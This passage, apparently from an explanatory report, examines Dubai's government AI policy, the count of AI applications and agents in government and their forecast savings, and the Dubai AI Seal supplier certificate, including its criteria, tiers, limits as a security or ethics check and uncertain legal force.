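*Dubai asks what happens the day after AI becomes normal* (Pereira, 2026) describes a talk by another speaker, Younus Al Nasser, who runs Digital Dubai's data and statistics arm. He said a newcomer to Dubai must now go to different providers for her visa, bank account, car and phone line, but in future she would ask once and the city would arrange everything. Khalfan Belhoul, the Foundation's chief executive, asked who the customer would be once AI agents did business with each other. Officials took these questions back to their teams and are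 supposed to return with answers at the next Dubai Future Week.

### Digital Dubai's AI policy

The clearest policy to come out of the Retreats belongs to Digital Dubai. In April 2025 it joined the Foundation in launching an AI Policy for Government Entities, which the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) traces to commitments made at the 2024 Retreat. The policy sets one governance framework for every department and rests on four principles:

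- explainability, which usually means that officials can give reasons for a system's output, such as a refused permit;
- human-centricity, or designing systems around the people they affect;
- interoperability, so that different departments' systems can work together;
- proactive regulation, or making rules before problems become widespread.

These principles are reasonable, but at the launch officials did not say whether departments must test a system before using it, tell residents when AI has helped decide their case, or get Digital Dubai's approval. They also did not mention a penalty for ignoring the policy.

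The link to the Retreat is plausible, because one of the four roundtables in 2024 was about data regulation and policy. But it is hard to check, because the Centre's planned reports on the discussions are not among the publications that officials listed at the end of AI Week 2025.

The later Retreats have had less visible effect. The Acceleration Taskforce came from the Centre's separate talks with chief AI officers. Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent, the plan to build government services around AI agents, at the 2026 Retreat, so the delegates' discussions that day are very unlikely to have produced it.

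Broadly, Digital Dubai writes the rules and counts the systems in use, while the Centre organises events, finds companies and brings the chief AI officers together. Their work overlaps in places. For example, both have trained staff, and the Foundation helped Digital Dubai with its reports on AI in government.

### AI systems in use by November 2026

Digital Dubai and the Foundation published the first Dubai State of AI Report in April 2025. It examined more than 100 use cases, many already running and others still in development. The second edition, released at the 2026 Retreat, counted more than 90 applications in operation at 20 government entities, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

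The two figures measure different things, so the lower number does not mean that AI use fell. Nor can readers calculate growth from them, because officials did not announce how many of the original 100 were running. Still, the second figure is the best evidence so far that Dubai's departments have moved beyond trials. A measure of use would make it more informative, since an "application" could be a chatbot that thousands of residents rely on or a tool that one office rarely uses.

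On the day of the Retreat, Sheikh Hamdan launched 93 AI agents that work inside the Government Resource Planning system, which Fast Company Middle East describes as a single digital framework for finance, human resources, procurement and asset management. 85 entities are due to benefit from the agents.

The savings are forecasts. Saseendran reports that officials expect the agents to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year. If the 812,000 working hours they hope to save are also a yearly figure, each task would save about 86 seconds, which is believable for jobs like checking an invoice or a leave request. The total would equal the work of roughly 400 to 450 full-time employees, or about five per entity.

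The forecast saving of 151 million dirhams is less certain. It works out at 186 dirhams (about $51) for every hour saved. The government would save that money only if it employed fewer people, paid less overtime or avoided hiring. If employees spend the time on other work, residents may get better service but the wage bill will stay the same. The forecast also needs to allow for the time staff spend checking the agents and correcting their mistakes.

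Little of this can be credited to the Centre on present evidence. Saseendran, writing about the agents, does not mention the Centre and quotes the head of Digital Dubai on the wider plan. Some of the 90 applications may have begun as pilots in the accelerator or as ideas from a task force, but large bodies such as the transport authority also have their own AI programmes. Digital Dubai could partly settle the question by publishing the origin of each application.

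## The Dubai AI Seal

The Dubai AI Seal is a free certificate for AI suppliers, intended to help departments identify which companies can build the AI systems they want to buy. The Centre launched it on 20 January 2025 in line with the Blueprint. The Seal may be the Centre's strongest influence on the market, because Dubai's Department of Finance has urged government entities to give AI contracts only to companies that hold it.

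### AI washing

AI washing means marketing a product as AI when it uses little or none. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* gives two American examples. In 2025, US prosecutors accused a startup founder of marketing a shopping app as advanced AI when workers in the Philippines and Romania did the work. A year earlier, the news site The Information reported that Amazon's "just walk out" shops, which have no checkouts, depended on thousands of contract workers in India who routinely had to step in.

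A milder version is probably more common. Mohammed Soliman, director of the technology and cybersecurity programme at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that companies often put sophisticated labels on basic algorithms and automation. Even honest suppliers can be hard to judge. Some established technology companies are still deciding what AI to offer, while those that seem to know the subject are often new and have little track record, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Seal launched to help accelerate growth of AI sector*.

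The Centre promises buyers "protection from irrelevant suppliers and AI washing", and the checks it has described should catch some of it. A company with no AI engineers and no AI projects ought to fail. But the founder of the shopping app might have passed by hiring a few engineers and signing some partnerships, because the alleged deception was in how the product worked. Amazon would almost certainly pass, since it employs many AI specialists, but if The Information was right, customers would not have learned about the workers in India from its certificate.

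### How a company gets the Seal

Businesses of any size can apply if they operate legally in Dubai, according to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025). They need a Dubai licence but can have their headquarters elsewhere, since the online form lets applicants give another location. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Dubai AI Seal identifying trusted AI providers* describes some of the other questions on the form, including whether the company:

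- develops AI or machine-learning libraries for other software developers;
- sells software as an AI product;
- uses AI in a product that it does not sell as AI.

The last question suggests the scheme is quite broad. A property website that uses machine learning to rank its listings could presumably apply, even if it has never called itself an AI company.

The Centre's staff then assess the application using the Dubai AI Business Activity Classification System, which has five categories: AI consulting, development, infrastructure, integration and ancillary services. The National reports that a company must have "proven and verified activities in Dubai" in one of them.

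The Centre does not appear to have published definitions of the categories. Infrastructure usually means data centres, chips and cloud services, and integration means fitting existing AI into a customer's systems. Ancillary services could include work as varied as labelling data and training staff. A company can therefore probably get the Seal without having built an AI model. That seems reasonable, because many departments need a competent installer more than a new model.

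Successful applicants receive a Seal with a tier and a unique serial number, which buyers can check on the Seal's website. This should stop companies from copying the Seal from a competitor. However, the number confirms only the company's status. Certified companies can display the Seal on their websites and in advertising, so it may appear next to a product that the Centre has never examined.

### The published criteria

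Officials say that they judge applications on six key areas, but the lists they have published vary. In October 2025, the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* gave the following:

- the nature of the company's activities and services;
- the number of employees who specialise in AI;
- current and future projects;
- partnerships in the public and private sectors.

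These make six only if current and future projects count as two, and public and private partnerships count as two. The Dubai Future Foundation's list on the Centre's website leaves out future projects, covers the "maturity and impact" of existing ones, and adds data security and transparency. Research and development carried out in the UAE also counts, according to Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal*.

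The Centre may have changed its criteria, or the different lists may be loose summaries of one longer document. It has not published a pass mark or explained how much each area counts, so a company cannot easily predict its result.

The Centre also doesn't seem to have published any rules on how long a Seal lasts, how a rejected company can appeal, or when it would withdraw a Seal. Applicants may receive such rules privately. They matter because a rejected company could lose government work, while a certified one could lay off its AI engineers a month later and keep advertising the Seal.

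### What the tiers measure

The six tiers, from lowest to highest, are E, D, C, B, A and S. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence says on its Seal page that it sets the tier by a company's activities, current and future projects, and economic contribution to the AI sector. Elsewhere on the page, it mentions only the economic contribution, with S for companies that have the greatest impact on Dubai's AI economy.

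The Centre does not say whether "economic contribution" means revenue, jobs, investment or a mix. All three tend to rise with a company's size, as do the numbers of AI specialists and partnerships, so large companies probably have a considerable advantage.

Suppose a department wants software that checks trade licence applications and flags those with missing documents. One bidder is a Tier S company with 400 AI specialists and contracts with 15 government entities. The other is a Tier E company with eight employees, whose only product does exactly this.

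The department tests both products on 1,000 old applications, including 200 it knows are incomplete. The large company's software finds 150 of the incomplete ones and the small company's finds 190, with about the same number of false alarms. If the department had chosen by tier, it would have bought the worse product. The large company's software could just as easily have done better, and the department could not have known without a test.

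The tier is not a security rating either. The small company might keep scans of applicants' passports on a badly protected server, or the large one might pass them to a careless subcontractor. The department would have to inspect how each company handles the data.

The tier still has some use. A company with many customers is more likely to be around in five years to fix its software, and it can probably send more people when something breaks. A department might sensibly accept slightly lower accuracy in return. The department could also learn most of this from the company's accounts and customer list.

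The tiers may also help big suppliers stay ahead. Government partnerships count towards the assessment, and holding the Seal makes them easier to win. If departments take S to mean "best", Tier S companies will win more projects and keep their grade more easily, while a small company with a better product may struggle to get its first contract.

### Security and ethics checks

Officials describe the Seal as a mark of quality and trust as well as a measure of economic weight. When the first companies received it, the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with first batch of companies* (2025) said buyers could use it to find companies with "the highest standards of quality, security, and responsible use". A month later, the office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* credited it with raising standards of "trust, transparency and accountability".

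The published criteria offer only limited support for this. Most of them concern what a company does, how many specialists it employs and whom it works with. The exception is the Foundation's listing of data security and transparency, which suggests that the Centre at least asks about them, though asking a company whether it encrypts its data is a much weaker check than hiring someone to try to break into its systems.

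Neither the Centre nor the Foundation appears to have published a technical, security or ethics test that applicants must pass. Omnix International, a technology company, received the Seal in 2026. *Omnix International recognized as Dubai AI Seal enterprise* (Consultancy-me.com, 2026) mentions a "rigorous due diligence process" but does not describe it. Due diligence can mean little more than checking licences, contracts and staff lists. The Centre may do more in private, perhaps for companies that handle sensitive data, but buyers cannot safely assume that it does.

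Some certified companies have made stronger claims about the Seal than the officials have. The chief executive of InnovaSense, one of the first recipients, called it "the gold standard for ethical and human-centric AI". X0PA AI (2026), a Singapore-based recruitment software company that holds a Tier E Seal, announced that recipients had demonstrated "transparent algorithmic decision-making processes" and ethical development frameworks.

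The Dubai AI Seal is weak evidence that X0PA AI's software ranks job applicants fairly, although the software may be fair. The Centre has not announced any test of whether it treats similar applicants differently because of, for example, their sex or nationality. An employer could easily take X0PA AI's announcement to mean that the Centre had examined how the software ranks applicants, but the Centre would need such a test to support that claim.

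ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is a useful comparison for the Seal. An organisation that follows it must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks of its systems, and keep checking and improving how it manages them. Outside auditors can certify the organisation against the published standard. TradeArabia's *DIFC first to get ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026) reports that the Dubai International Financial Centre, the city's financial free zone, was the first financial centre to gain this certificate.

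ISO certification does not prove that a particular product is accurate either, since a well-managed company can still make a poor one. But a buyer can read the standard to see what the auditors were looking for. The financial centre also has a separate certification framework, published in 2024, for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. Baker McKenzie says it supports compliance with the centre's data protection law. Because this framework covers the systems themselves, it is closer to what a worried buyer needs.

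### Whether government suppliers must hold the Seal

Companies do not have to apply for the Seal to do business in Dubai. Official statements since the launch have differed on whether they need it to sell AI to the government.

In January 2025, the Dubai Protocol Department announced that companies wanting to partner on "UAE and Dubai government projects" must have the Seal. Gulf News understandably treated this as a rule already in force in *'AI Seal' now mandatory for UAE, Dubai government partnerships*. In April, the Dubai Media Office also wrote that the initiative "mandates" certification, but only for the Dubai government's AI projects.

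By May, sources were now describing the Seal as a future requirement. The Dubai Media Office said that it "will be a prerequisite" for upcoming projects, and Varghese (2025), in *UAE goes AI*, described it as "not currently mandatory".

That October, following directives from Sheikh Hamdan, the Department of Finance "urged" government entities to restrict contracts for AI services and consultancy to certified companies. The same announcement also describes this as an instruction, a directive and a requirement. Abdulrahman Saleh Al Saleh, the department's director general, spoke of "urging" entities and, in the next sentence, of "requiring" certification. The department also told entities that they must inform their AI suppliers of the requirement.

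The department said the step "aligns with" Article 15 of Dubai's procurement law, the Government of Dubai's *Law No. (12) of 2020* (2020). That article requires a company doing business in the UAE to be licensed there and authorised to provide what the government is buying. The article cannot be the source of a duty to hold the Seal, because the Ruler issued the law more than four years before the Seal existed.

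Other parts of the law could give the instruction legal force. Under Article 5, entities must follow the procurement policies that the Department of Finance adopts, and a contract that breaches them is voidable "where the public interest so requires". If the department has formally adopted the Seal requirement as one of these policies, the requirement binds the entities the law covers. Article 16 also lets an entity set its own conditions for bidders, so Dubai Municipality, for example, could require the Seal in a tender without waiting for a general rule.

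Even a binding policy would not apply to every entity. The law exempts entities whose own legislation sets special rules for contracts, and the chairman of the Executive Council can exempt others.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public law, resolution or formal procurement policy that makes the Seal compulsory for every government AI contract, though the department may have sent entities a binding circular without publishing it. The lack of a published requirement may matter little in practice, because few department heads would want to ignore an instruction from Sheikh Hamdan. Many entities will probably turn away uncertified companies. *Is your Dubai AI business certified?* (Nayeem, October 2026) states that the Seal "unlocks government contracts", and the Centre's new accelerator for AI agents also works with companies that hold it.

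A strict rule would exclude more companies than the procurement law does. The law allows entities to hire companies licensed in other emirates and, under certain conditions, foreign companies that operate outside the UAE, but only companies with a Dubai licence can get the Seal. An AI company based in Abu Dhabi could meet the law's licensing requirement but be unable to get the Seal without setting up in Dubai. This may be part of the rule's appeal to officials who want AI companies to move there, but it could leave departments with fewer bids, even though the law directs them to invite as many suitable companies as possible.

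It is also unclear which contracts count as AI. The October announcement covers "AI-related" services and consultancy but does not define the term. A contract for a chatbot clearly counts, but one for accounting software in which AI is one feature among hundreds might not.

The Seal probably has little force outside Dubai's government. The launch announcement mentioned UAE government projects, but Dubai's Department of Finance has no authority over federal ministries. Baker McKenzie was also unsure whether federal bodies or other emirates would recognise the certificate.

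Even when an entity insists on the Seal, Article 14 of the Government of Dubai's law still requires it to verify a supplier's technical capabilities, integrity and past performance. The Seal could save some time at the start by screening out companies with no real AI business, but the entity would still need to test the product.

### Applications and awards

The first companies received their Seals in April 2025, during Dubai AI Week. There were nine of them, according to Consultancy-me.com's *Beinex one of the first companies to receive the Dubai AI Seal* (2025). That matches the number of companies that the Dubai Media Office named in May:

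- e& and IBM, both in Tier S;
- Beinex Consulting;
- CSP Solutions;
- iO Health;
- CAMB.AI, which makes translation and voice software;
- Prop-AI;
- Rounak;
- InnovaSense.

Officials gave no tier for the last seven.

The Centre had received 325 applications by May. That figure was probably a few weeks old by then, since Middle East AI News reported that Omar Al Olama, the federal AI minister, had given it at the AI Retreat in April. It is a good response for a scheme only three months old, though applying was free and officials had told companies that they would need the Seal for government work.

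The Centre received 325 applications for the Seal and had awarded it to nine applicants. It had probably not finished assessing most of the other 316, so the small number of recipients does not imply that it rejected the rest.

The Centre continued to award Seals in 2026. X0PA AI announced its Tier E certificate in January, and Consultancy-me.com reported Omnix's award in March. The Centre does not appear to have published a total for 2026, a breakdown by tier or the number of applications it has rejected. Company announcements are a poor basis for estimating these figures, because a company in Tier S has more reason to publicise its grade than one in Tier E, and rejected companies are unlikely to announce the result.

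### Soliman's warning about box-ticking

Soliman told The National that Dubai was wise to try to bring order to a "noisy AI market", that the early signs were encouraging, and that other cities and countries should take notice. But he added that "the follow through matters", and that the Seal would lose its value if certification became a box-ticking exercise.

Neither the Centre nor the Foundation appears to have replied to him publicly. His warning is fair, because companies can easily treat counts of engineers, projects and partnerships as boxes to tick. A company could give its ordinary programmers new job titles or sign a partnership agreement that leads to no work. The Centre would have to check what these people and partners do.

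The Centre also wants the Seal to speed up the growth of Dubai's AI industry, and Saeed Al Falasi, the Centre's executive director, has described the scheme as part of an effort to attract leading technology companies. This aim can conflict with giving buyers a certification they can rely on, because lenient certification would please those companies while buyers need the Centre to be willing to reject applicants. The number of rejected applications and the main reasons for rejection would be the simplest evidence that it is.
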